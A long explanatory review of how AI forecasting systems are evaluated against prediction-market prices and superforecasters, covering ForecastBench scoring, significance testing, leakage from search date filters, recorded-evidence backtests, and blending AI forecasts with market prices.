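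Under the benchmark's original rules, if a model left a market question unanswered, Karger and colleagues filled in the crowd's forecast from the due date. They acknowledged that this might seem too generous, but they didn't want teams to gain an advantage by collecting prices from market websites. A model that skipped a market question therefore got the same score as one that copied the crowd's forecast from that date. Missing forecasts now count as 50%, and an entry must answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard.

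### Testing 527 entries against the price

A score above 72.26 could be luck. Dominus therefore tested whether each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions did better or worse than the market by more than chance would explain. For each entry, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples from its questions, with repeats allowed, and calculated the adjusted score in each sample. The spread of these scores shows how much the result depends on which questions happened to come up. If the middle 95% of the scores lie entirely on one side of zero, the entry's difference from the market price is statistically significant by the usual standard.

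By that standard, 437 entries were worse than the price and two were better. The two were Cassi's entry from May 2026 (A = −0.0220, 95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecaster median (A = −0.0173, interval −0.0354 to −0.0016).

With so many tests, a few false positives are almost inevitable. A forecaster who is exactly as good as the price has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. If all 527 entries were like that, we would expect about 13 to look better by luck. Most are clearly worse than the price, so Dominus set those aside and considered the remaining 90. Two of the 90 looked significantly better, which is about the number we would expect (2.5%) if none had a real advantage.

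Dominus then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction, to limit the expected share of false positives among the reported findings to 5%. The procedure ranks the results by p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real difference. With 527 tests, the strongest result needs a p-value of at most 0.05/527, or 0.000095, the second strongest needs at most twice that, and so on. Cassi's p-value was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017, so neither passed. After the correction, no entry was significantly better than the price and 442 were significantly worse.

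Correcting for multiple tests increased the number of worse entries from 437 to 442 because the procedure becomes more lenient when many results are strong. The threshold for the 442nd result on the list is 0.05 × 442/527, or about 0.042, which is easier to meet than the 0.025 on each side of an ordinary 95% interval.

The same feature makes it very hard to identify a single winner. With 2,000 random samples, the smallest possible p-value was 0.0005, more than five times the threshold for the strongest result. At least six entries would have needed that p-value before any could pass, so "none better" was the likely result even if one or two entries had a real advantage. More samples wouldn't have changed the outcome in this case, though, because 0.004 is well above the minimum.

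The superforecasters also had only 57 resolved market questions. By a rough calculation, a forecaster with a true advantage of 0.0173 and similarly variable results would need about 200 questions to have an even chance of reaching 0.000095. The test gives strong evidence that most entries are worse than the market, but only weak evidence that the best ones are no better.

The correction is meant to stop someone from searching through 527 results and presenting the luckiest as a discovery. Dominus argues that it doesn't apply to Cassi and the superforecasters, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute highlighted Cassi's performance on market questions in its July post, and Good Judgment focused its reply on the superforecasters. If we had planned only two tests, even a strict correction would set the threshold at 0.025, and both results would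 pass.

This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, because ForecastBench's organisers chose them as the human comparison in 2024, before they had made any forecasts. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had reached the top of the market rankings. The August test reused many of the results that had put it there. The highest scorer on a long list is likely to have been lucky, and testing it on the same data doesn't remove that luck. A cleaner test would use only Cassi's questions that resolved after the July post.

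The institute had reported a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, but that came from a test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The test found no significant difference between them, which doesn't show whether either was more accurate than the market.

Murphy's experiment also shows how hard it is to demonstrate an advantage over the price. It compared several systems with a baseline that submits the market price, on 200 market questions from two ForecastBench rounds in autumn 2025. All of the systems had the price in their prompts. Murphy's own system scored 2.3 index points above the baseline. On the rounds they had entered, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 1.9 points below it and Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B 0.6 points below. None of these differences was statistically significant. Murphy's system was 0.1 points behind the price in the first round and 5.1 points ahead in the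 second, two weeks later, but even the 5.1-point lead, on 100 questions, was not significant.

### Which price to use as the reference

Dominus's opening summary describes the 442 entries as worse than "the price they were handed", but the test compares them with the due-date price, which was not the one in their prompts. This makes the test harder. A model that copied the shown price would have an expected adjusted score of +0.0076, and with enough questions it would count as significantly worse than the market. Some of the 442 may therefore have done no worse than the price they saw.

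The choice of market price matters most for the superforecasters. Dominus and Vaticinus both analysed the July 2024 round and got similar Brier scores for the superforecaster median, 0.083 on 57 questions and 0.087 on 56. But the market scored 0.100 in Dominus and 0.131 in Vaticinus, so the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 in the first and 0.044 in the second.

Much of this gap probably comes from the age of the price. Dominus used the due-date price, while Vaticinus used the price recorded with the questions ten days earlier. The two market scores differ by 0.031 here, compared with an average ten-day difference of 0.0076 over all rounds, but with so few questions, a few large price movements could produce a difference of that size. The two analyses also used slightly different sets of questions.

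The fairest reference for judging the superforecasters would be the market price at the moment each one last submitted a forecast. They worked over nine days, so some of their forecasts drew on news that came out after the earlier price, which gives them an advantage over it. The due-date price puts them at a disadvantage because it reflects everything traders had learned by the final day, which may include news that came out after a superforecaster's last update. Using the price at each last submission would probably give an advantage between 0.017 and 0.044.

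Which market price to compare an AI system against depends on which prices it could see. A baseline model with no web access saw only the price it was shown, so comparing its forecast with that price shows whether its adjustments helped. A system that searched the web on the due date could have found the latest price, so beating an older price is only weak evidence of forecasting skill.

### A falling score with no new forecasts

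In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the leaderboard showed superforecasters at 75.6 and Cassi at 76.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts since July 2024, so their lower score doesn't mean they got worse. AI had improved considerably, even though its score barely rose.

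The superforecasters' index fell because C rose. Their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173, but C is an average over all resolved market questions, so it changes as more of them resolve. Dominus estimates that it rose by 37% between April and August, from about 0.056 to 0.077, because the market had done worse on the newly included questions. The index for submitting the due-date price fell as well, from 76.31 to 72.26.

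We can remove this effect by converting the published figures back to adjusted scores. The best AI's index of 75.8 in April corresponds to a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of (1 − 0.758)², or 0.0586. Subtracting April's C of 0.0561 gives an adjusted score of +0.0025, so the best AI was then slightly worse than the due-date price. Cassi's adjusted score in August was −0.0220. Relative to the market, the best AI score had improved by nearly 0.025, which is more than the superforecasters' advantage over the price. The published index rose by only 0.8 points because the increase in C offset most of the improvement.

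Changes in C also affect how large a lead looks. In April, Good Judgment converted the index figures to Brier scores of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI, and said the AI's error was about 50% larger. With August's C, the same two sets of forecasts would have Brier scores of 0.060 and 0.079, and the AI's error would be about 33% larger. The percentage is smaller with August's C because the same difference of 0.02 is divided by a larger superforecaster score.

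The square root in the index has a similar effect. In April, the superforecasters' Brier score advantage of 0.0173 over the due-date price was worth 4.0 index points. In August the same advantage was worth 3.3, because a given difference in Brier score changes the square root less when the scores are higher. A lead can therefore shrink on the leaderboard even if neither side has changed.

The superforecasters' overall index, which combines market and dataset questions, has fallen too. Kučinskas and colleagues reported it as 70.6 when they introduced the Brier Index, and a blog post by Lightning Rod put it at 69.3 by July. The leaderboard's public file contains Brier scores until March 4, 2026, and the Brier Index after that, under the same column names. A chart that runs across that date would show a huge jump, with lower scores being better before the change and higher scores after it.

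Index figures from different sets of questions can't be compared directly either. Submitting the market price scored 81.5 in Murphy's experiment, but about 71 or 72 on the August leaderboard, depending on which price was used. The market had done better on Murphy's 200 questions. An AI that scored 78 would have scored well below the market price in Murphy's experiment and well above it on the August leaderboard.

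Adjusted scores are safer to compare but imperfect, because subtracting the market's Brier score fully corrects for difficulty only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on hard and easy questions. Dominus found that the advantage varies. When the market's Brier score on a question is higher by 0.10, the average forecaster's is higher by only about 0.067. The average forecaster also does best relative to the market on questions priced near 50%, and worst on those priced near 0 or 100%. A forecaster who happened to get mostly uncertain questions would therefore look better than an equally skilled one who got mostly settled questions.

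This could have distorted the comparison between humans and AI, since they answered different questions. Dominus checked by reweighting the questions to match the superforecasters' mix, and estimated the effect from the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market. The superforecasters' adjusted score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. They had more questions in the middle of the range but fewer near the extremes, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

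Dominus recommends that ForecastBench show the copying score on its leaderboard and that people quote the adjusted score instead of the index. Readers could then see whether a system had improved on the market price it was given. The new superforecaster round planned for autumn 2026 will replace the human forecasts from 2024, but the published index will still change whenever C changes.

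## Keeping human forecasts out of the AI's evidence

The simplest way to measure how well an AI forecasts on its own is to leave the market price out of its prompt. This works for a model without tools, such as ForecastBench's baseline models, but a model that can search may find the market's page. Paleka and colleagues mention a Manifold question about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it, and explaining their bets, since May 2023, so an AI that opened the page could have copied both the forecast and the reasons for it.

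### Taking away search

One remedy is to have the AI answer only from what it learned in training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* gave six models only the text of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On the half that resolved after mid-2025, four of Anthropic's Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Giving every question the same probability, the share that resolved yes, would have scored about 0.216. Three of the four models had training data that ran past the start of that period, so they may have seen some of the outcomes. The fourth, Opus 4.1, had the best score.

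Without search, newer models also do only modestly better than giving the base rate for every question. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) backtested eight models on 287 questions, with July 1, 2026 as the forecast date. The best model without tools, Claude Opus 5.5, had a Brier Index of 55.0, equivalent to a Brier score of 0.202. Answering 62% every time, the share of questions that resolved yes, would have scored 0.236.

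These scores are weak evidence of how well the AI systems people use can forecast, because those systems can read the news. Taking away search doesn't fully remove human forecasts either. If a question was open before a model's training data ended, the data may include old market prices and the arguments behind them, as with the Olympiad question.

### Blocking market sites

Researchers can instead let the AI search but block the sites that publish market prices. Wang and colleagues blocked 14 prediction-market domains and checked each address before and after any redirect, so that a link on another site could not lead to a market page. Afifi and colleagues also blocked known copies of market sites. *AIA Forecaster* blocked the largest markets and found that showing its system the market price still improved the system's Brier score from 0.085 to 0.075. This suggests that the system's searches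 had not already found all the information reflected in the price.

The best current models can score close to the market even with market sites blocked. Wang and colleagues had a Polymarket price for 54 of their questions, recorded about a minute before the forecast date. With search, six of the eight models scored from 1.8 Brier Index points below the market to 2.7 points above it. Without search, all eight scored below it, by 1.8 to 10.8 points. When searching, the models probably found much of the public information that traders had used.

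This result is weaker than matching a busy market on a large set of questions. The researchers set no minimum trading volume for the questions they took from Polymarket, and half of those markets traded less than about $10,400 in total. A price with so little money behind it may be easy to match. AI agents wrote another 21 of the 54 questions, which the researchers later matched to Polymarket contracts. For 19 of these, the contract used a different source to settle the question or a different rule for postponements, so the price was a forecast of a slightly different question.

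Blocking a list of sites doesn't remove newspaper articles that quote market odds. To remove those, a program has to examine each search result.

### Why backtests need a second filter

In a backtest, the program also has to remove anything published after the forecast date. Blocking market sites doesn't help with this, because the outcome of an election or a football match appears in ordinary news.

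Many researchers have relied on search engines' date filters. Paleka and colleagues explain why these are unreliable. Website owners update old pages without changing the publication date, sidebars on old articles show new headlines, and the search engine may not have an accurate record of when a page first appeared.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran web searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions, restricted to dates before each question opened, and collected roughly 100 pages per question. A language model judged whether each page contained information from after that cutoff. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

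One 2021 question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017 that its owners had updated with launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a link in the margin to news of a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by not mentioning the event. For a question about a war between the US and Iran before 2024, the search found a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

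El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page revealing the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only the clean pages, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked the most. Almost all of the apparent benefit of search therefore came from leakage.

A stricter approach is to have a language model screen every page before the forecaster sees it. Wang and colleagues did this and withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. They didn't give the screening model the question or its answer, because a filter that has the answer can distort the evidence. In an earlier system they cite, the filter was given the answers and withheld a legitimate prediction of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction had come true.

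Page filters can't correct the order of the search results. Today's search engines rank old pages using information about what happened later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020, they got pages about US politics, although few people connected the date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A forecaster that sees those results gets a hint even if every page predates 2020. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* acknowledges that its checks can't recreate a past search ranking, and it doesn't claim that its document collection is free of leakage.

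### Recording the evidence in advance

A fixed archive avoids both live market pages and today's search rankings. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built one from 18.8 million dated news articles and let 12 models search it, showing them only articles from before each forecast date and never the market's forecast. Search improved every model's score, but all 12 did worse than the market. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546 and the market 0.498. (These Brier scores add up the errors over several possible outcomes, so they are higher than the others in this section. Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771.)

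The archive's contents matter a great deal. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) found that access to Reddit posts improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models. But the test included only questions for which the archive contained strong evidence for the outcome that occurred. A forecaster at the time could not have known which questions those would be, so the test probably overstates how much an archive helps.

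Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, recorded search results while the questions were still open. A page retrieved before an event can't reveal its outcome, whatever date the page carries. They chose 150 questions from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, all due to close within two weeks and priced between 10% and 90%. From September 14, 2026, their program searched for evidence on each question every two days, using four commercial search services. A language model wrote queries to find the source that would settle the question, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and reasons the likely outcome might not occur. If one service's results left a gap, the model could send that service up to two more queries. The researchers collected 614 snapshots of the evidence, containing about 131,000 search results.

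Once the outcomes were known, each model received the snapshots in chronological order. The models couldn't run their own searches. At each snapshot, they read the evidence, gave a probability and wrote notes for the next one. The program hid any item dated after the snapshot and any item that showed the question's own market price. The price filter removed 6.5% of all search results. Because all the models read the same evidence, differences in their scores reflect how well they used it. The test doesn't measure how well a model chooses its own searches.

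Tao and colleagues also used the recordings to test date filters directly. For 60 settled questions, they reran two of the original queries after the outcome, asking three of the services for only pages from before the last snapshot. The fourth, Parallel, had no suitable filter. The results made the outcome nearly explicit for 43% of the questions with Serper, which returns Google's results, 60% with Tavily and 92% with Exa. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 with the evidence recorded live, compared with 0.194 with the filtered results from Serper, 0.137 with Tavily's and 0.080 with Exa's. Someone who had run only the later searches could have concluded that Gemini was far better than the market.

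### What ForecastGym found

With the live evidence, every model did worse than the market. The table shows Brier scores for the 144 settled questions at the last snapshot before each event. The models read Tavily's results.

| Forecaster | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 |
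| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (unranked) | 0.266 | 0.208 |
| Market price | – | 0.176 |

Without evidence, none of the models scored better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Tao and colleagues left GPT-6.1 Sol out of the ranking because OpenAI released it after the events, though its poor score without evidence suggests that it hadn't learned the outcomes in training.

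ForecastGym didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which was among the eight models in the backtest by Wang and colleagues. That may be one reason the models in that backtest came closer to the market. Those models could also choose their own searches, and some of the markets they forecast had very little trading. ForecastGym's results therefore don't show that current AI needs to see the market price to match the market.

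The choice of search service mattered more than the choice of model. Gemini scored 0.212 with Parallel's evidence, 0.213 with Exa's, 0.218 with Tavily's and 0.255 with Serper's. This range of 0.043 is larger than the 0.027 between the best and worst ranked models, although most of it comes from Serper. About four in five web addresses came from only one service. When two AI systems do their own research, the one with the better score may simply have a better search service.

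To find out why the models did worse than the market, Tao and colleagues also took the 111 snapshots with the largest gaps and had Gemini, which now knew the outcomes, look for a fact that would have improved each forecast. They attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models never saw as to information they saw and misread. One misread question was whether the Panama Canal would have more than 225 transits in a week. Every model read that traffic limits would allow at most 226, yet three still put the chance at 43% to 60%, compared with the market's 6%. Information was missing on a question about an album's first-week sales, where every projection the search services found was 46,000 or less. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. Traders had probably seen sales or streaming data that the searches didn't reach.

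This breakdown is only a rough guide, because Gemini was judging its own errors along with those of other models, and it is easier to say which fact mattered once the outcome is known.

The models did nearly as well as the market on ordinary sports bets, where the gap was at most 0.004. These bets made up more than half of the snapshots, so almost all of the overall gap came from other questions. The models may not have worked out the sports forecasts themselves, because match previews often quote bookmakers' odds, and a filter for the question's own market price might not remove those odds.

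A model's forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information that the price lacks. If so, combining the two should improve on the price alone. Tao and colleagues averaged the four ranked models' forecasts and mixed that average with the market price. The average alone scored 0.219. The mix scored 0.189 when the average had half the weight and 0.179 when it had a fifth, still slightly worse than the market's 0.176.

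A smaller weight would not have rescued the mixture. If m is the market price, p the models' average forecast, y the outcome and w the weight on the models, the squared error is

(m − y)² + 2w(m − y)(p − m) + w²(p − m)².

Calculated from the published scores, the average error of the last forecasts is about 0.176 + 0.009w + 0.034w², where w is the weight on the models. The middle term is negative when the models disagree with the market in the right direction. Here it is positive, so any weight on the models made the forecasts worse. Over all the snapshots it was close to zero, so small weights on the models neither helped nor hurt much. With only 144 questions, a small real contribution could have gone unnoticed.

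Simulated trading didn't show an advantage either. Under one rule, the program bought a dollar's worth of contracts whenever a model's forecast differed from the price by more than five percentage points. Selling at the next snapshot lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, and the loss was statistically significant for three of the four models. Some of the loss came from trading costs, because selling early means paying fees and the gap between buying and selling prices a second time. Prices also tended to move away from the models' forecasts. Holding the contracts until the questions settled lost 4 to 6 cents per dollar, but these estimates were too uncertain to rule out a profit.

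In another version, Gemini saw the price and chose its own trades. It moved its forecast about halfway to the market's, which improved its Brier score by 0.018, but the score was still 0.010 worse than the market's. Its trades lost about 5 cents per dollar, a loss that was not statistically significant.

### Questions no crowd has forecast

If nobody has forecast a question, there is no crowd forecast for the AI to find. ForecastBench's dataset questions nearly meet this condition because they have no market page.

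The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and that 17 entries now ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which uses only those questions. These entries can't have copied market prices for these questions. The comparison still relies on superforecasts from 2024.

The main objection to dataset questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute partly accepts, is that they reward looking up data more than judgment. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues pointed out that the questions followed a few templates and that about half of ForecastBench's whole question bank came from a single database of armed conflict. An AI system that works out how to handle one template can reuse the method on hundreds of questions. Good Judgment extends the objection to some market questions. For example, it thinks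 a forecaster can use climate records to answer most of the question of whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

Finding the right data and working out a base rate are real forecasting skills, and many practical questions need little else. These results are somewhat encouraging for a retailer who wants to know whether next month's sales will exceed last year's. They are much weaker evidence that an AI can forecast whether two governments will sign a treaty, because there may be no useful series of past cases.

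Researchers can write new questions about one-off events, but writing them fairly after the fact is hard. *FutureSim* (2026) uses questions written from news articles, and models answer them by searching a dated collection of news. News reports mostly cover things that happened, and questions based on them can be oddly specific. In another dataset, Paleka and colleagues found a question asking whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would ask without knowing the answer. Even simple classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on that dataset.

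Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using calendars and news from before the forecast date to find events that were still pending then. AI agents wrote 254 of their 287 questions this way, although the researchers acknowledge that outcomes were visible during some of the writing. GPT-6 Astra, with search, had a Brier Index of 58.4, or a Brier score of 0.173, on the questions it answered; it declined some, mostly about politics. Always answering 62% would have given a Brier score of 0.236 on the full set. Most of the questions had no market price, so researchers would have to recruit human forecasters to find out whether people would have done better.

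Even when a question has no market, people have often forecast something very similar. One such question asked whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%. Economists publish forecasts of that figure, and an AI could find them in the business news. ForecastBench's questions about share prices have the same problem, because today's price already reflects what investors expect.

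### Expert opinion and lost evidence

No filter removes all human judgment from the news. Wang and colleagues describe a question about a film's opening weekend on which all the published box-office forecasts were too high. Their filters correctly let those forecasts through, since they were public at the time. The models followed the forecasts and were wrong, so their answers still depended on what people expected, even though market prices were blocked.

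A filter that removed every prediction would also remove some of the best evidence. When search helped the models in this backtest, the useful information was sometimes a central bank's guidance on its own plans. That guidance is a forecast by the people who will make the decision, and any competent human forecaster would use it. A filter can reasonably remove only forecasts of the exact question, such as its market price.

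Removing articles that quote human forecasts can also remove other evidence. For example, an article that quotes the odds on an election may report a new poll. ForecastGym checked whether facts the models had missed were in the items that the price filter removed.

Filters meant to remove information from after the forecast date also remove legitimate pages. In an audit of 502 search responses for *AIA Forecaster*, a language model flagged 81 as containing such information, but 65 of those contained none. Wang and colleagues withheld any page whose timing remained unclear and didn't replace it. In a sample of 700 forecasts, web pages filled only 66% of the places reserved for them in the search results.

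Afifi and colleagues give an example in which a date filter kept recent evidence from the AI. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026, using information from before June 11. Two of its three searches returned nothing. It also tried to open a Wikipedia article on the negotiations, but the filter rejected the page because it contained a date one week after the cutoff. Opus had to rely on reports from February and earlier, and gave a 35% probability. The market, which had no such restriction, was at 11%, and the meeting did not take place.

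Filtering out pages can also make an AI look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues note that a page removed for containing later information may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome. A forecaster working at the time would have read that version and might have believed it, but the AI never sees it.

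## What an AI adds to the forecast already available

Filters can't remove every human forecast from an AI's evidence, but that may not matter to a user who already has a market price and wants to know whether the AI's forecast would improve on it. The user can't tell this from the AI's score alone, because an AI could score well just by repeating the price, and one that scores worse than the price may still have noticed something the traders missed.

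### Why subtracting the market's score is not enough

When AIs answer the same questions, subtracting the market's Brier score from each AI's score to measure what it adds doesn't change their ranking, because we subtract the same number from every score. An AI that ranked first by copying the market price still ranks first. For example, if three AIs score 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15 and the market scores 0.09, the differences are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06, which are in the same order as the original scores.

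*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* subtracted the market price's score from each entry's score in 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and the rankings stayed the same in every round. In the July 2024 round, 14 of the top 15 language-model entries had the price in their prompts, and the subtraction changed none of their ranks.

Subtracting the market's score can change the ranking when forecasters answer different questions. One superforecaster in that round ranked 15th of 23 by Brier score but first by difference from the market. That person's questions were harder, since the market scored about 0.17 on them, compared with about 0.075 on those of the person with the best Brier score. Subtracting the market's score was useful because it corrected for difficulty, but it didn't measure independence from the market. A statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty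 gives the same ranking whether or not we subtract the market's score first.

Like the copying score, the subtraction shows whether a forecaster beat the price, but it shows little about forecasters who fell short. Suppose two AIs both score 0.01 worse than the market. One copies the price with random errors. The other does its own research and makes more mistakes than the traders do, but also catches some of theirs. Only the second AI's forecasts could improve the market's, even though both AIs have the same score.

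### Blending two forecasts

We can tell these AIs apart by combining each one's forecasts with the market's. If g is the forecast already available and f is the AI's forecast, the blend is

g + λ(f − g).

A weight λ of 0 on the AI's forecast keeps the market's forecast unchanged, a weight of 1 replaces it with the AI's, and a negative weight moves it away from the AI's. The economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger studied combinations like this in 1969. If the best weight is zero, statisticians say that the market's forecast encompasses the AI's, meaning that the AI's forecast adds nothing to a blend of the two. An encompassing test checks whether the weight on the AI's forecast differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

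Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out the best weight for the Brier score. Let y be the outcome, d = f − g the AI's disagreement with the market, and e = g − y the market's error. The blend's error is then e + λd, and its Brier score is

B + 2λM + λ²A,

where B is the market's Brier score, M is the mean of d × e, and A is the mean of d². This is smallest when λ = −M/A, and the improvement over the market is M²/A.

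M is negative when the AI tends to disagree with the market in the right direction, while A measures only how much the two disagree. The table gives worked examples for three invented questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market forecast (g) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| AI forecast (f) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | |
| Outcome (y) | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Disagreement (d) | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
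| Market error (e) | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 | |
| d × e | −0.14 | −0.03 | 0.12 | M = −0.0167 |
| d² | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.16 | A = 0.07 |

The AI's forecasts are better than the market's on the first two questions but badly wrong on the third. Its overall Brier score is 0.260, worse than the market's 0.223. But the best blend of the two gives the AI a weight of 0.0167/0.07, or about 0.24. The blended forecasts are about 0.65, 0.72 and 0.40, and their Brier score is 0.219, slightly better than the market's.

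Setting λ to 1 gives the AI's own score, B + 2M + A, so the AI is less accurate than the market whenever M is greater than −A/2. Its best weight is positive whenever M is below zero. When M is between −A/2 and 0, the AI is therefore less accurate than the market but still useful, and its best weight is less than one half.

How much an AI adds therefore depends on how far its mistakes overlap with the market's. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates existing forecasts. The same applies to combining AIs. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, so a second model often adds little to the first. Grok 4 improved the combinations more than its accuracy alone would suggest, because its forecasts were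 less like the other models'.

### Testing the weight on new questions

The improvement M²/A can't be negative, so a weight fitted to a set of questions will appear to help on those questions, or at worst do nothing, even if the AI's forecasts are random. With few questions, the weight can also be absurd. If we fit it to only the first two questions in the table, where the AI was right to disagree, the best weight is 3.4. On the third question, that weight gives a forecast of 0.3 + 3.4 × 0.4, or 166%.

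A fair test chooses the weights for the AI and the crowd on one set of questions and scores the blend on another. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, did this with an early system that searched for news, summarised the articles and averaged six forecasts from versions of GPT-4. The best blend on a set of earlier questions gave the crowd four times the system's weight. On 914 separate test questions from five forecasting platforms, the system had a Brier score of 0.179, the crowd 0.149 and the blend 0.146, a small improvement over the crowd.

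The system's news search and extra training seem to account for most of what it added. GPT-4 without either scored 0.206, and blending its forecasts with the crowd's scored 0.150, slightly worse than the crowd alone. With news but no extra training, the blend scored 0.148.

The system was most useful when the crowd was unsure. On questions where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the crowd scored 0.240, the system 0.238 and a simple average of the two 0.233. *TimeSeek* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models, which were most competitive with the market when its price was near 50%. The size of the models' errors had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.41 with the size of the market's, so the two were often wrong on different questions. No model or pair of models beat the market overall.

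### Weak models can still help

Tiwari and colleagues ran a much larger test, on 4,974 resolved questions. They used four models that anyone can download, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family. The models received the question, its resolution criteria and the forecast date, but no news and no human forecast. For 520 questions about things like economic data, the forecasts already available came from statistical models. For the other questions, they came from the markets Polymarket and Manifold and from forecasting crowds.

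Before the comparison, the researchers calibrated these external forecasts. If events priced at 10% happen only 5% of the time, anyone can improve the price by lowering it, and an AI shouldn't get credit for that. They fitted all the weights in date order, so that the blend for each question used only questions that had already resolved. Each source had its own weights, which the program pulled towards the overall weights when the source had little history. For a source with 50 resolved questions, the program mixed the source's own weights and the overall weights equally.

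Combining the AI models with the external forecasts improved accuracy, even though each model was less accurate than those forecasts on its own. The best single model had a Brier score of 0.0946, 24.94% worse than the calibrated external forecasts' 0.0757. Combining all four models with the external forecasts lowered the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

The improvement is small and less certain on new data. On 1,173 later questions the researchers had set aside, the gain was about the same size (0.0023 compared with 0.0025), but its 95% interval, −0.0004 to 0.0049, includes zero. They estimate that confirming an effect of that size would have taken about 1,800 separate events, and they had 947.

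The models helped least on questions that many people had already forecast. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the market and crowd questions by participation within each source, using trading volume and the number of traders or forecasters, and divided them into four equal groups. They calculated the gains in the table by fitting a simpler blend to the earlier questions in each group and scoring it on the later ones.

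| Participation | Average weight on the models | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.202 | 0.0020 |
| Second quarter | 0.149 | 0.0013 |
| Third quarter | 0.083 | 0.0007 |
| Highest quarter | 0.029 | 0.0001 |

The difference between questions with many forecasters and those with few remained after the researchers controlled for the source, the time until resolution and how close the forecast was to 0 or 100%. A plausible explanation is that a large crowd's forecast already reflects most of the information a model has. But the two groups of questions may differ in other ways, and the researchers do not claim that the number of forecasters caused the difference.

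*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also found a gain, in specialised markets on whether particular words will come up, for example in a company's earnings call. Blending the market's probability with a forecast from a model told to evaluate that probability improved predictions.

Seeing the human forecast can improve a model's score but reduce what the model adds to that forecast. When Tiwari and colleagues repeated their experiment with the external forecast in the prompt, the models' own Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, and their average distance from the external forecast fell from 12.6 to 7.2 percentage points. The improvement available from combining the two forecasts fell by more than half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072.

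A model can move towards the market without losing information. If it always moved halfway from its own estimate to the price, every disagreement d would halve. M would then halve and A would fall to a quarter, so M²/A would stay the same, and a user could recover the original blend by doubling the weight. In the experiment, the best weight on the models fell instead, from 0.133 to 0.063. The models must have moved unevenly, giving up some useful disagreements. Tiwari and colleagues think imitation is a likely reason but say their results don't prove it.

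A benchmark that shows models the price can therefore reward a change that makes them less useful to someone who already has the price.

### A stronger system on two kinds of market

The models in that experiment couldn't look anything up. *AIA Forecaster* tested a system with search, which the investment firm Bridgewater built mainly on OpenAI's o3 model. Ten agents research each question separately. A supervising model looks for disagreements between them, runs further searches to settle them, and changes the agents' average forecast only if its confidence in the change is high. Language models tend to forecast too close to 50%, so a final formula moves the answer further away, turning 60% into about 67%.

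On 498 questions from ForecastBench's July 2024 round, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076 and the superforecaster median had 0.1110 (p = 0.15). On the 76 market questions among them, the system scored 0.0753 and the superforecaster median 0.0740 (p = 0.43). The researchers called the two statistically indistinguishable. The system stayed slightly ahead when they also applied the formula that counters hedging to the superforecasters' forecasts, using the setting that suited the superforecasters best. These results date from November 2025, eight months before the Forecasting Research Institute reported that another system had overtaken the superforecaster median on market questions.

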